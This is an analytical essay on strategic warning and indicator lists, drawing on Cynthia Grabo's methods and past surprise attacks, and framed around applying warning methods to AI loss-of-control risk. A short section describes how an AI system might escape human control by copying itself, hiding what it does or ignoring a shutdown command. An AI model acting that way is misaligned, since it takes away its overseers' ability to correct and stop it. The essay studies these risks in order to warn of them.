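# Strategic Warning and Warning Indicators for AI Catastrophe

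## Strategic warning and the AI risks it would cover

Strategic warning is the branch of intelligence work that tries to alert a country's leaders to a grave threat while they still have time to act. Its main tool is indications and warning (I&W). Analysts list in advance the steps an enemy would take before attacking, watch for signs of those steps, judge what the signs mean and report to the people who can respond. British and American intelligence officers developed the method in the late 1940s, when they feared a surprise attack by the Soviet Union. Governments later also sought warning of terrorism, political upheaval and cyber attack. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applies the method to AI systems that escape human control. How well it works for AI depends partly on what its inventors assumed about the enemy.

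### Why warning became a separate job

Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 without declaring war. As Grabo (2002) recalled, the attack discredited older ideas of how wars begin. Long-range weapons soon made the prospect of another surprise attack even more frightening. Cynthia Grabo joined US Army intelligence shortly after Pearl Harbor and specialised in strategic warning from 1949 until she retired about thirty years later. *Anticipating Surprise* condenses her classified textbook of the early 1970s, which remains the fullest account of strategic warning by someone who practised it.

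*The Next War*, a history of Canadian, British and American warning, traces the first indicator lists to the crises of 1948 in its chapter *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*. After the communist coup in Prague that February, analysts looked for signs that the Red Army would seize Berlin. The British drew up a checklist and passed it to the Americans, who produced a much longer one of 112 indicators. The British then cut that list to 81. According to a possibly apocryphal story, President Truman asked during the Soviet blockade of Berlin later that year who was keeping track of all these indications. When the State Department proposed a joint watch committee in 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) objected that this was its job. Officials were still negotiating a charter when North Korean tanks crossed into South Korea in June 1950.

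The Korean War ended the delay. Within weeks, a committee drawn from several agencies was meeting at least once a week. After a merger with an Army body that autumn, the Watch Committee was responsible for alerting the government to any Soviet or communist intention to start a war. From 1954 it had a permanent staff, the National Indications Center. Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, an article in the CIA's in-house journal, describes the weekly routine. The staff of 25 sifted incoming reports from Friday to Monday and circulated a draft agenda on Monday afternoon. Each agency held its own meeting on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning the committee reviewed the evidence for two or three hours and wrote its conclusions during the meeting, and the printed report went out on Friday. Patton admitted that the routine was ponderous, but it trained the agencies to argue things out together,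 and in a crisis the committee at least once got a conclusion to the White House within an hour of being called.

A separate staff made sense because ordinary intelligence reporting focuses on the latest news. Grabo argued that the best warnings usually came from patiently reviewing material weeks or months old, including items that had seemed worthless when they arrived, and that analysts who spend a crisis writing briefings have no time for this. The staff also needed to know about American operations, since it might otherwise mistake a Soviet reaction to one for preparation to attack. For this reason, the National Security Council agreed in 1954 to tell the committee about significant American operations abroad.

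How much warning the system could give depended on how the enemy would prepare. According to an official estimate from 1954, there would be between thirty days and six months of warning if the Soviet Union mobilised for a full-scale war, but by 1957 there might be only a few hours, or none beyond what radar could give.

The CIA's internal memorandum *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975) records the end of the Watch Committee. Critics had complained for years, partly about a "least common denominator approach" in which the need for agreement weakened the conclusions. A Strategic Warning Staff with posts for ten analysts took over on 3 March 1975. A national intelligence officer for warning later led the work, until the director of national intelligence abolished the post in 2011. *Indications and Warning Methodology for Strategic Intelligence* (Kimmelman, 2017) links the post's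 end to policymakers' growing preference after the Cold War for details of the next event over forecasts of distant ones.

### The basic terms

Strategic warning comes early enough for leaders to choose and carry out countermeasures. It does not have to include a prediction of when the attack will come. Davis's *A Watchman for All Seasons*, another article from the CIA's journal, gives an example from 1968. Several weeks before Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia, American warning officers reported that the Soviet Union was militarily ready to intervene if its leaders thought it necessary. Tactical warning comes when the event has begun or is so close that only immediate defence is possible. A radar station gives tactical warning when it detects bombers in flight. Davis also cites Paul Revere's ride through Massachusetts in April 1775 as an example of tactical warning.

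Davis's example of strategic warning is at best a modest success. Grabo thought it was risky to report that an enemy could do something "if he chooses", because a busy reader may conclude that the enemy hasn't decided yet.

An indicator is a step or sign that analysts name in advance and would expect to see before the event. An indication is evidence that an indicator is occurring. For example, "The Soviet Union readies its civil defences" could be an indicator. If embassy staff in Moscow then notice that some metro stations have closed and that fire engines have left their usual stations (Patton's example), they have an indication. Patton used "indicator" only for major actions the Soviet Union had to take before it was ready to fight, while Grabo included steps that an adversary "should or may take". Grabo's definition covers more warning signs, but an adversary can skip an optional step,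 so its absence is less reassuring.

Practitioners have never agreed on what strategic warning means. Grabo conceded that it "has no single, accepted definition", and Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found little more agreement half a century after she wrote her textbook. Proctor, then a research fellow at the US National Intelligence University, categorized the ideas in manuals, articles and book chapters, then did the same with 11 expert consultations and the notes of a workshop for about 25 officials. Some definitions were based on time. One put strategic warning at six months to two years before the event, while a 2017 Defense Department handbook put it at months to years and added a middle level, "operational" warning, at days to weeks. Other definitions depended on whether the danger was general or specific, or on whether the recipient was a president or a field commander.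 Proctor's earlier paper, *(Re)defining Warning* (2023), cites a 1979 directive under which national warning included strategic warning but excluded tactical warning.

Proctor would drop both words. A fixed period lets an office disown any threat that falls outside it. No single period suits every threat, since a government may have to budget for a new technology years ahead but can respond to a massing army in months. There is solid evidence that usage conflicts, because the rival definitions are in print. The case for Proctor's replacement vocabulary is weaker, because Proctor, a former senior analyst in the Defense Department's warning network, sorted the material alone and accepts that somebody else might build a different theory from it.

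Grabo's 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence* avoids most of the trouble by defining warning in terms of what leaders can still do. By that definition, three days' notice is strategic if that is enough time for a countermeasure, while a year's notice is too short if the only remedy takes two years.

### From list to action

Warning has five steps: listing the indicators, collecting evidence, judging it, conveying the judgment and acting on it. Davis illustrated the early steps with an invented country, Great Frusina, which threatens a small neighbour allied to the United States. Most analysts would study the quarrel itself, while the warning analyst would consider whether it is cover for a surprise attack on the United States. The warning analyst has a list of indicators to check, including whether Great Frusina's submarines are outside their normal waters, what state its heavy bombers are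 in, and whether anyone is crating art treasures and moving them out of the capital.

Collectors use the list to decide what to look for, and the paintings show how a sign is judged. The neighbour has no bombers or missiles that could reach Great Frusina's capital, so Great Frusina would have little reason to hide its art if it expected only a local war, but good reason if it expected American retaliation. Hiding the art therefore has high diagnostic value, meaning that it is much more likely if the threat is real than if it is not. Troop exercises near the neighbour's border would be a weaker sign of an attack on the United States, since Great Frusina would hold them in either case.

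The warning threshold is the level of evidence or probability at which analysts issue a warning or an agreed action begins. Patton's colleagues used several thresholds, moving from general unease to a warning that further steps might mean war, and then to a flat statement that an attack was coming. A low threshold gives more time to respond but produces more false alarms, which lead to the cry-wolf effect, where people lose trust in later warnings because earlier ones seemed false.

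Grabo treated it as an axiom that a warning does not exist until it reaches the policymaker, who "must know that he has been warned". A worrying phrase deep in a long report does not count, even if the agency can cite it afterwards as proof that it saw the danger. In the 1987 version she added that the leader must also trust those who give the warning enough to act on it. This readiness to hear, believe and act on a warning is usually called receptivity. Her example of its absence was Korea in November 1950, when the interagency committee then responsible for judging enemy intentions had warned that a major Chinese intervention was likely, but no one ordered a halt to the American advance.

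Grabo concluded that a warning has failed if action was needed and none followed. Proctor found that serving officers now tend to set a lower standard for success. Older writings mostly demanded action, whereas the people Proctor consulted overwhelmingly said that a warning should prompt a decision, even if the decision is to do nothing. The newer standard keeps intelligence officers out of policymaking, but it also lets them count a warning as a success when a leader hears it, decides not to act and meets disaster.

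### Loss of control and misuse

AI agents are programs that pursue a task through many steps with little supervision. As of late 2026, they can often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or longer, either alone or in large teams. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research behind their successors.

Strategic warning would cover two kinds of AI catastrophe, loss of control and misuse. Loss of control means people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does. Misuse means people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm.

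The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides loss of control into two forms. In the passive form, people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. A bank or ministry might do this in small steps, each sensible at the time, because its rivals were doing the same and the system had usually been right. In the active form, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. This can happen because someone designed or instructed them to, or without anyone intending it. Researchers have given most attention to the active, unintended kind. In January 2025 the experts disagreed about how likely it was within the next several years, which the report attributed to mixed evidence.

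Official definitions of loss of control differ, as do those of strategic warning. The 2026 edition of the safety report, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), reserves the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets beside the 2025 safety report, refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a similarly broad definition, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. A model that sometimes ignored a shutdown command could meet the European definition while its developer still had many other ways to stop it, but it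 would fall far short of the 2026 report's definition. A warning officer who used the European definition would soon seem to be raising false alarms to a minister who had the 2026 report's in mind.

The boundaries of misuse are also unclear. Computer Weekly reported that the 2026 safety report's "malicious use" category includes cyber attacks, manipulation and the effects of AI-generated content, most of which falls far short of catastrophe. Misuse overlaps with active loss of control when someone deliberately builds a system to escape control.

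Analysts can look for signs of either danger in laboratory evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. They can also look in the world for warning shots, which are visible, limited AI failures that might alert people before a much worse one.

For warning, the main difference between the two dangers is the adversary. A group that wants to use AI in a biological attack has to recruit people, obtain materials and practise, and analysts can list those steps in advance, much as Grabo's colleagues listed the steps to war. Such a group is far smaller and quieter than an army, and Grabo called terrorism "possibly the most difficult of all types of warning", but the group still has a plan that someone may discover.

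Loss of control may involve no plan for analysts to discover. In its passive form, nobody intends the outcome. In its active, unintended form, a system might well take preparatory steps, such as copying itself or hiding what it does, but analysts have no enemy doctrine or earlier wars to learn those steps from. Intelligence officers traditionally define a threat as capability plus intent. Proctor argues that this definition fits only dangers that depend on somebody's decision. For sudden shocks and slow shifts in complex systems, Proctor would ask instead whether conditions are ripe for them.

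The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually, though there is no past case to base this forecast on. If it is right, there will be time to notice, but people watching a slow change get used to it because each month looks so much like the last. Warning officers call this problem the creep of normalcy.

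## Cynthia Grabo's method for building and reading indicator lists

Grabo's method assumes that the enemy has a plan and that an analyst can list the preparations for it beforehand. She thought most warning failures came from analysts who had plenty of signs but misread them, so she gave more advice on reading signs than on listing them.

Grabo came to intelligence from graduate study at the University of Chicago and was a senior researcher and writer for the Watch Committee throughout its existence. She set out what she had learned for other analysts in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1972). She wrote the handbook in her own time, without a commission from any agency, and believed it was the first of its kind. The Defense Intelligence Agency printed it as the first of three classified volumes. Her 1987 monograph is a short text for college courses.

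The handbook opens with a story in which someone reminds a group of intelligence officers that indications analysts had foreseen both the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention that followed. A newcomer replies that the analysts couldn't have done a very good job, because no one had believed them. Grabo thought the remark described much of the problem of warning. She also credited the method with a "demonstrably good record" in these and other crises, but her evidence can't establish that.

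### Three sources of indicators

Grabo took indicators from logic and long precedent, the adversary's doctrine, and the adversary's conduct in a recent crisis. Logic gives only the most basic indicators. Any country that starts a war must supply its forces, move or alert them, and give the order to attack, and most will also prepare their public. These indicators apply to every army, so a collector in a particular city can't tell from them what to look for.

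Analysts draw the details of a list from the adversary's military doctrine, because officers in a crisis tend to do what they were trained to do. Suppose a country's law lets the army recall reservists for at most three months in peacetime. If the reservists are still serving in the fourth month, the government may have passed a secret wartime decree. Most improvements to the lists came from learning more about an adversary's rules, organisation and habits.

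Grabo valued what a country had done in a real crisis above any amount of theory, provided the crisis was recent enough to reflect how its army currently worked. She preferred crises that had ended in fighting, because nobody could then doubt that the preparations were genuine. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, for instance, analysts made several changes to the Soviet lists. But a compiler who mainly studies crises that ended in war learns what attackers do and much less about how often governments take the same steps when they are bluffing, frightened or about to settle.

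### Long lists without a timetable

The first lists treated the Soviet Union, China, North Korea and the Vietnamese communists as a single bloc. During the 1950s, analysts wrote special lists for places such as Berlin and the Taiwan Strait, where a conflict would begin differently. The agencies later tried to replace these many lists with single agreed ones, and wrote separate lists for the Soviet Union and China after the two fell out. By 1972, the United States, Britain and Canada had also agreed on shared lists.

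The lists grew because collectors needed specific things to look for. An entry such as "mobilisation of manpower" is too vague for someone watching a railway station, so compilers broke it into a dozen or more separate actions. Supply and transport usually had at least as many entries as any other topic. The agencies sometimes issued a short list of the most critical steps alongside the full list.

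Compilers at first sorted the entries into long-range, intermediate and short-range preparations, since building submarines takes years and handing out ammunition takes hours. But the order of events varied too much for this to work. One Soviet regiment reportedly received its ammunition in May 1968, more than three months before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and then had to give it back. In 1956, by contrast, the Soviet Union made all its preparations to suppress the Hungarian revolt within a few days. Reports could also arrive weeks late, making old steps look new. Most compilers therefore dropped the time phases, along with some preparations so slow that they revealed little about any particular war.

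Even a major mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the steps on a full list, and collectors will see even fewer. For example, if a list has 200 entries and the coming war requires 60 of them, but collectors detect only 15, the analyst will have ticked 7.5 percent of the list by the eve of the attack. Compilers also kept entries that collectors would probably never detect, in case of a lucky report. Every crisis also produced some steps that nobody had listed.

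The proportion of items ticked on an indicator list is a poor measure of danger. Grabo wrote that ticking off items "has never produced warning, and it never will". She admitted that field collectors rarely consulted their lists and that analysts at headquarters often left theirs in a safe or a drawer. In a crisis, a collector needed precise instructions about the local area and relief from routine requests. She thought the most useful part of a list might be writing it, because analysts who had to agree on each step learned in detail how the adversary would go to war.

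### Keeping the file

An analyst using the method copies out each raw report that might matter, with its source and the date of the event. Grabo insisted on filing reports by when the event happened rather than when the report arrived, so a July report of troops moving in March goes under March. The analyst may then see that several preparations started in the same week, which suggests that the leaders made a decision shortly before.

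The analyst builds a chronology from this file, with a brief entry for each development, rumour or unexplained oddity, including moves by the analyst's own side. Grabo considered the chronology the most useful technique anyone had devised for warning, though few analysts kept one because it took so much time. She warned against using the entries on the indicator list as file headings, since a rigid filing system has no place for unexpected information. She also wanted offices to keep their files on old crises. For ten years, hardly anyone asked for studies of the Soviet response to the 1956 Hungarian revolt, but they suddenly became useful in the summer of 1968.

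Critics objected that a chronology makes unrelated events look connected just because they happened at the same time. Grabo conceded that this could be a fair complaint, but replied that after a crisis, people nearly always judged more of the information relevant than they had during it. This is a weak reply, because anyone who knows that an attack took place will find traces of it in more of the reports. A better test would be to compile chronologies for years when nothing happened and count how many seemed to show a plan.

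The file must also separate steps that haven't occurred from steps nobody could check. If a collector reports "troop movements, negative", headquarters needs to know which roads and barracks the collector visited. Grabo wanted analysts to avoid the phrase "we have no evidence that" when they had little chance of getting the evidence. In 1962 thousands of Soviet troops left for Cuba with tanks and missile equipment, and no rumour of their departure reached the West from inside the Soviet Union. Western intelligence noticed the force only because it had to travel by ship.

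Grabo was similarly skeptical of routine reports that all was well. She estimated that conditions are normal about 95 percent of the time, so an office that received no information could report every day that the situation was normal and nearly always be right. Years of correct reports are therefore almost no evidence of whether the office would notice an attack coming.

### From build-up to intent

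Under an old military rule, intelligence officers estimate what an enemy can do, not what it intends to do. The rule makes sense for a field commander, who has to prepare for anything the enemy can do. Grabo thought it was wrong for national intelligence, partly because capabilities are often just as hard to judge as intentions. American intelligence greatly overestimated Soviet missile strength in the 1950s, while underestimating Soviet ground forces, quite likely by a third or more. Intentions can be easier to judge, as when North Vietnam plainly meant to supply its troops in the South through Laos but analysts struggled to work out how much was getting through.

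Grabo's central inference was that the larger a military build-up is, and the further it departs from normal behaviour, the more likely the government is to attack. Calling up half a million reservists takes workers out of the economy, and taking lorries from farms at harvest time puts food at risk. A government that only wanted to bluff could use threats and propaganda, which cause far less disruption at home. She asked readers to imagine the German high command in the spring of 1944, which could reasonably infer the Allies' intentions from the armies gathered across the Channel in Britain.

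Grabo allowed for exceptions. A government may be preparing to defend itself, or its opponent may give in before the fighting starts. In the second case she would still say that the government had meant to attack if it had to. That may often be true, but it makes the inference from a build-up to an intention to attack hard to disprove, because war would confirm the intention and a settlement wouldn't rule it out.

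To judge a sign's diagnostic value, Grabo asked how often it had appeared in peacetime, including in crises that ended without war. She thought a few signs, such as full national mobilisation or the release of nuclear weapons to commanders, were so rare outside war that it was misleading to call them ambiguous. She also looked for urgency. The Soviet Union strengthened its forces along the Chinese border slowly, over years, and she cited the pace as a reason to read this as a gradual build-up of strength. But an attacker with plenty of time can hide its urgency, as North Korea did in 1950.

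Because collectors see so little, warning analysts have to generalise from a sample. This caused constant quarrels with order-of-battle analysts, who track which enemy units exist and where they are. Order-of-battle analysts normally accepted a new unit only after identifying and locating it, whereas warning analysts treated the units they could see as the minimum. Order-of-battle analysts took ten months to accept that two North Vietnamese regiments had reached South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65. Warning analysts, working largely from Hanoi's public appeals for recruits, argued that North Vietnam might have doubled its armed forces, and a year later their colleagues agreed. Grabo wanted supervisors to hear both groups in a crisis and not to give order-of-battle analysts a veto.

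She then put the military and political evidence together with five questions:

- Is the leadership committed to the goal?
- Could force achieve it, at least in part?
- Does the military capability exist, or is the country building it?
- Have the peaceful options run out?
- Is the risk tolerable?

If the answer to all five questions is a firm yes, military action is likely, and each no makes it less likely. Grabo's answers, given in hindsight, matched the outcome in two cases. She answered yes to all five questions for Israel's attack in June 1967. Only the first answer was a clear yes for the Soviet quarrel with China in 1969, which did not become a full-scale war.

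The questions worked poorly for Egypt in 1973. The Israelis in particular thought that Egypt was too weak to win and that the risks were too high, so two of the answers seemed to be no. President Sadat attacked anyway, having correctly calculated that even a military failure could bring the political result he wanted. The questions were also little help in understanding the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba, which Grabo could explain only as a gross miscalculation. An analyst has to answer the questions as the adversary would, and information about the adversary's thinking is what analysts most often lack.

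### A short list at work: Manchuria in 1945

In 1945 Japanese intelligence watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for about six months. Indicator lists did not yet exist, but Grabo described the episode in enough detail for readers to compare what the Japanese saw with the kind of entries she recommended.

| Indicator | What Japanese intelligence observed | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
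| Military traffic takes over the main railway | Heavy military movement eastward; analysts had estimated that an attack would need at least 100 days of it on the Trans-Siberian | Preparation on the scale of a major offensive |
| Combat forces gather in the region | A build-up lasting about six months | A growing capability to attack |
| Supply and rear-service troops follow | By late July, they made up almost all the traffic | The combat forces were already in place |
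| Commanders order the attack | No further warning | Nothing, since collectors seldom detect this step in time |

The useful sign was that trains on the same railway switched from carrying combat units to carrying support personnel and supplies. Japanese analysts concluded that the Soviet Union could attack at any time after 1 August, and it attacked on 8 August. They could tell from the rail traffic when Soviet forces would be ready, but not which day they would attack.

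Grabo argued that warning is not a forecast that an attack is imminent, because an army that is ready may still wait. Its supplies may be late, the weather may be bad, a mediator may have stepped in, or its leaders may disagree. It may also change the date because it suspects a leak. In the 1987 monograph, Grabo called timing one of the hardest parts of warning. The most visible troop movements often finish before the supply build-up does, so analysts may expect an attack too early and then relax when nothing happens.

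New signs may also become scarcer in the last ten days or two weeks before an attack, because the enemy has finished its visible preparations. Someone who reads only the latest reports may think the threat has eased. Grabo wanted analysts to warn as soon as the accumulated evidence made an attack probable, and to keep the warning in force through the lull.

### Deception, dissent and judgment

Analysts can usually tell when information is being withheld from them, but they don't notice a successful deception. The best deceptions reinforce what the victim already believes. Grabo noted that simple tricks keep working even after they become well known, such as describing a deployment as an exercise or offering talks on the eve of an attack. Countries have often hidden the time, place or strength of an attack. Long-term aims are much harder to hide, so a government may instead encourage the belief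 that it will pursue them peacefully.

Grabo's modest remedy was for analysts to learn the common tricks and stay alert to them. The supply entries on the list probably give better protection, because an army on exercise has little reason to empty several reserve depots at once or stock drugs for large numbers of wounded. Grabo thought medical support might differ more between peace and war than any other kind of supply, and some analysts felt that intelligence had neglected it.

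In Grabo's experience, the most accurate judgments in a crisis often came from a minority. These people were usually scattered across several agencies, so the normal practice of footnoting an agency's dissent did not capture their view. Long expertise did not guarantee accuracy, and specialists on the Soviet Union were among those least willing to believe that it would put missiles in Cuba.

Grabo wrote that there had probably never been a warning failure in which nobody was right. This is plausible but proves little, because among hundreds of analysts somebody will expect almost any outcome, and people seldom count the minorities who predicted attacks that never came. It is easier to defend her narrower advice that supervisors should give more weight to people who have read the evidence than to senior officials who have not, and should ask for dissenting views because junior analysts are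 under pressure to keep quiet.

The analyst must finally commit to a judgment about how likely an attack is. Grabo did not think warning officers should always assume the worst, since constant alarm would destroy their credibility. She wanted them to decide whether each piece of evidence pointed to war, peace, something in between or nothing. A former chairman of the Watch Committee repeatedly told colleagues that this review mattered far more than how they organised the report. Analysts have to finish the review before all the evidence is in, and Grabo found that some well-trained researchers could never get used to that.

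### What gets in the way

*Anticipating Surprise* ends by listing nine common impediments to warning. Analysts may fail to examine all the evidence, or lack the specialist knowledge to understand it. They may focus too much on the latest reports, trust their preconceptions over the facts, misjudge the timing or avoid a clear conclusion. They may also search for harmless explanations, hesitate to alarm their superiors and fear being wrong.

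Preconceptions can lead people to reject strong evidence. In the mid-1950s, an intelligent and experienced supervisor refused for weeks to accept that the Soviet Union was preparing to send arms to the Middle East. The supervisor reasoned that it had never exported weapons outside the communist world and so never would.

The search for other explanations is harder to judge, because Grabo also told analysts to test their evidence against several hypotheses. She objected to people who dismissed each sign separately, with a new excuse every time. Suppose there are five signs, and each has an even chance of being harmless. If their causes are unrelated, the chance that all five are harmless is one in 32. But if a single large military exercise could explain all five, the chance may still be close to one in two. A sceptic therefore deserves a serious hearing for one explanation that covers the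 whole pattern, but probably not for five separate ones.

People seem more reluctant to raise an alarm the higher their rank, because senior people have to act on a warning or take it to someone who must. In Grabo's experience, intelligence officers chose restrained language to look professional, though outsiders often expected them to exaggerate to seem important. A policymaker who expects exaggeration will discount a warning that its writer has already toned down.

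Analysts also have a career incentive to be cautious, because a false alarm is an obvious mistake, while a missed attack can be blamed on insufficient evidence. Grabo thought the fear of raising a false alarm was the main reason warnings were worded too cautiously. Her evidence was mostly what she had seen in the office, along with a conversation with a supervisor who blamed this fear for the weak judgments before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. She was well placed to observe the problem, but she was also explaining why other people had rejected conclusions she thought were right.

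### How strong the evidence is

Grabo's three texts are the testimony of one practitioner, and the last is an abridgement of the first, so the agreement between them adds little evidence. Her testimony is still valuable because she followed the raw reports through many crises over about thirty years and could describe mistakes that rarely appear in official histories. She is most convincing on how offices behave, such as why late reports go astray or why a committee weakens its conclusions.

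Grabo is less convincing on how well the signs predict an attack. Her cases are mostly crises that she and her colleagues remembered because something dramatic had happened. To know whether heavy military rail traffic is a good sign of war, someone would have to count how often it occurred in the many months that ended peacefully. Answering her own question about how rare a sign is requires this count, but she relied on experienced judgment instead. Anyone who applies her method to AI will start without a measured rate of false alarms.

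Such a count would be difficult. Grabo pointed out that we can rarely show that a warning helped a country avoid disaster. If leaders respond to a warning and no attack follows, the warning may have prevented the attack or may have been mistaken. Many of the records were also secret when she wrote.

Grabo included cases that count against the method. Before East Germany sealed off West Berlin in August 1961, analysts carefully studied real signs of a coming move but predicted the wrong one. They expected the East Germans to take the milder step of cutting off access to the city from the surrounding countryside.

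She also described one case in which the method gave reason for calm. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, people who had not expected it began to fear that Romania would be next, and a senior official wanted to assume the worst. Warning analysts found almost no build-up on the Romanian border, and no invasion came. A larger set of cases like this would show whether analysts can use the lists to distinguish danger from ordinary tension.

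In a footnote to *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo cites an experiment that Robert Folker published in 2000, using two well-documented international scenarios. It indicated that analysts who knew a structured way of comparing hypotheses had an advantage. This supports her advice to consider several explanations for the evidence, but the experiment did not test indicator lists. Another footnote cites Isaac Ben-Israel, an Israeli intelligence analyst who later reviewed the evidence available before the 1973 war. Grabo usually reasoned from fragments to a general conclusion, whereas Ben-Israel started from the hypotheses and looked for information that would disprove them. His approach offers some protection against seeing a pattern in coincidences, but his analysis was also done in hindsight.

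Some social scientists have argued that failures of warning are inevitable. Grabo answered that significant signs had nearly always been available, even if people had ignored or misread them. This does not refute the argument, because signs that stand out afterwards may have been impossible to pick out from thousands of others at the time. Her further point, that intelligence does not have to be perfect to be useful, is stronger.

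Writing later, Proctor agrees with Grabo that warning guards against surprise, that analysts must communicate it explicitly, and that it should persuade decision-makers in time for them to respond. But he finds that the field still lacks an underlying theory. He also wants analysts to think about possibilities over probabilities, whereas Grabo described every warning as an assessment of probability. The difference is smaller in practice, because she too wanted intelligence to report unlikely dangers when the consequences would be grave enough.

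The larger difference concerns threats that nobody is watching yet. Proctor distinguishes closely monitoring a specific threat from what he calls exploratory warning, which means searching a changing world for new dangers. Indicator lists suit monitoring, because people must identify a threat before they can list the steps towards it. Loss of control over AI fits neither category well, because people have named the danger but have never seen it happen.

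## What past crises show about the gap between strategic and tactical warning

Grabo wanted analysts to warn as soon as an attack looked probable, without predicting its date. Leaders usually want a date, because mobilising an army is expensive and they don't want to do it months early. In most of the six crises below, somebody could see the danger well before anyone could say when it would come.

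### Western Europe, 1940

Germany had been at war with Britain and France for eight months before it attacked in the west on 10 May 1940. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin about nearly every attack date Hitler set, beginning with 12 November 1939, and about the postponements. According to Grabo, Hitler reportedly postponed the attack 29 times, many of them at the last minute.

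Oster gave a week's notice of the final date, but the Dutch ignored it and did not alert their forces. On 9 May, French intelligence firmly predicted an attack the next day, but the French seem to have ignored the warning after several false alarms. Only the Belgians went on general alert, and Belgium still surrendered within three weeks.

Oster's earlier reports had been true when he made them, since Hitler had meant to attack on those dates. But a Dutch officer who judged Oster by results would have seen a source who was repeatedly wrong. Germany still intended to attack and had changed only the date, so each postponement was only weak evidence that it had given up.

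Such delays are common. Grabo cites an unpublished 1969 study by Barton Whaley of 162 planned attack dates. Attackers kept to about 51 percent of them, postponed 44 percent and moved 5 percent to an earlier date. Delay can also discredit a correct warning. In October 1969, American intelligence analysts began forecasting a North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos. They dropped the forecast after eight weeks because readers were losing faith in it, although they still thought it was right. They renewed it in January, and the offensive came in mid-February.

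### Korea, 1950

Grabo's accounts of the North Korean attack are hard to reconcile. In the introduction to *Anticipating Surprise*, she counts it as a success for indications analysts, who forecast it correctly, though no one believed them. Later in the book, she calls it both a strategic and a tactical surprise. In her 1987 monograph, she wrote that it caught the intelligence agencies "largely by surprise".

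The details she gives support the second account. For at least a year, about one report a month had said that North Korea would attack on a particular date. The report for June looked no more reliable than the others, and Grabo thought that North Korean or Soviet intelligence might have planted most or all of them. Few collectors were watching North Korea, because officials did not expect an attack. Analysts detected some of the final preparations but took them for exercises. South Korea had not alerted its forces.

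Both accounts could be true if a few analysts expected the attack but their agencies did not accept their view. Grabo allows for this possibility by writing that US intelligence had not expected it "at least by official admission". But she gives no name, date or document for the forecast. Even if the forecast was genuine, we would need to know how many other attacks the same analysts had predicted. The case is therefore poor evidence that indicator lists work.

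Another account blames leaders. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, cites a study by Douglas Borer and two colleagues, who hold that American intelligence clearly warned of the Korean War but that the president and defence leaders did not recognise the warning. This is hard to reconcile with Grabo's description of June 1950, though it fits the Chinese intervention later that year somewhat better.

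Even there, the record is mixed. On 3 October, China told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that it intended to intervene. It then did nothing visible for three weeks while American and other UN troops advanced north, and analysts in Washington increasingly believed it had missed its chance. In the week before the first contact with Chinese troops on 26 October, the interagency warning committee reported an increasing probability that China had decided against open intervention. The committee's later warning was right, but nobody could tell when the main offensive would start. The offensive came in late November, after a month's delay that had encouraged false confidence.

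### Czechoslovakia, 1968

Soviet leaders were openly alarmed by Czechoslovakia's liberal reforms. Soviet units were at the border from May, and by about 1 August the deployments looked largely complete. American intelligence reported that the force was ready to invade. After the Soviet and Czechoslovak governments reached a tenuous agreement, American analysts emphasized the danger less, even though supplies were still moving and the force was growing stronger. Soviet leaders met on 16 and 17 August, and their troops invaded shortly before midnight on 20 August.

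American analysts had said that the Soviet Union could invade but put off judging whether it would. They seem to have expected a clearer final sign that never came. Some policymakers complained that nobody had warned them specifically, and many people blamed the intelligence collectors. Grabo thought the collectors had done outstanding work and that invasion remained a grave danger for as long as the troops stayed in place. She also suggested that the Soviet army might have planned to invade on 20 August all along. In that case there was no delay, and the Americans had thought the army was ready before it was.

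Better warning would probably have made little difference to the military outcome. Grabo conceded in 1987 that no amount of warning could have changed it, because the invading force was overwhelming. Other governments could at most have prepared politically.

### Israel, 1973

Israel's defence plans in 1973 depended on tactical warning. Planners assumed that Egypt's preparations would give them 48 hours' clear notice, enough to call up the reserves and move them to the border. Israeli intelligence also had an informal checklist, known as "the Concept", under which Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to prevent a counterattack deep into its territory.

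Egyptian doctrine called for any war to begin with air strikes on enemy airfields. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, therefore watched Egypt's air force and concluded that it could not act before the winter. But Egypt had decided that Israel's air defences were too strong, so it planned to begin with a ground assault across the Suez Canal. Grabo had advised compilers to draw indicators from an adversary's doctrine, but here that led analysts to watch the wrong preparations.

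Egypt also supplied harmless explanations for what the Israelis saw. It had held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, so Israel was used to seeing troops there. About a week before the war, it announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists for the latest exercise. On 4 October it said publicly that it had released 20,000 reservists.

Senior Israeli officers realised only on 5 October 1973 that the military build-up was not another exercise. Israel ordered a partial call-up the next morning, and Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon. Israel had misread the signs, but its leaders were also reluctant to mobilise. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) notes that they had received warnings but feared that mobilising would damage the economy and might encourage their enemies to prepare for war.

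A commission of inquiry later recommended that Israeli intelligence make more room for dissent. Copple sees the same failings in Israel's surprise at the Hamas attack of October 2023. Fourteen months before the attack, Israeli intelligence officers dismissed a report of the plan as "aspirational".

### Ukraine, 2022

American and British intelligence warned their governments about three months before Russia invaded Ukraine, and Washington made much of the warning public. Russia moved large forces towards the border and, as the Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) notes, disguised its preparations as training exercises. Field hospitals appeared near the border in the last days before the invasion. Grabo considered such medical preparations especially telling.

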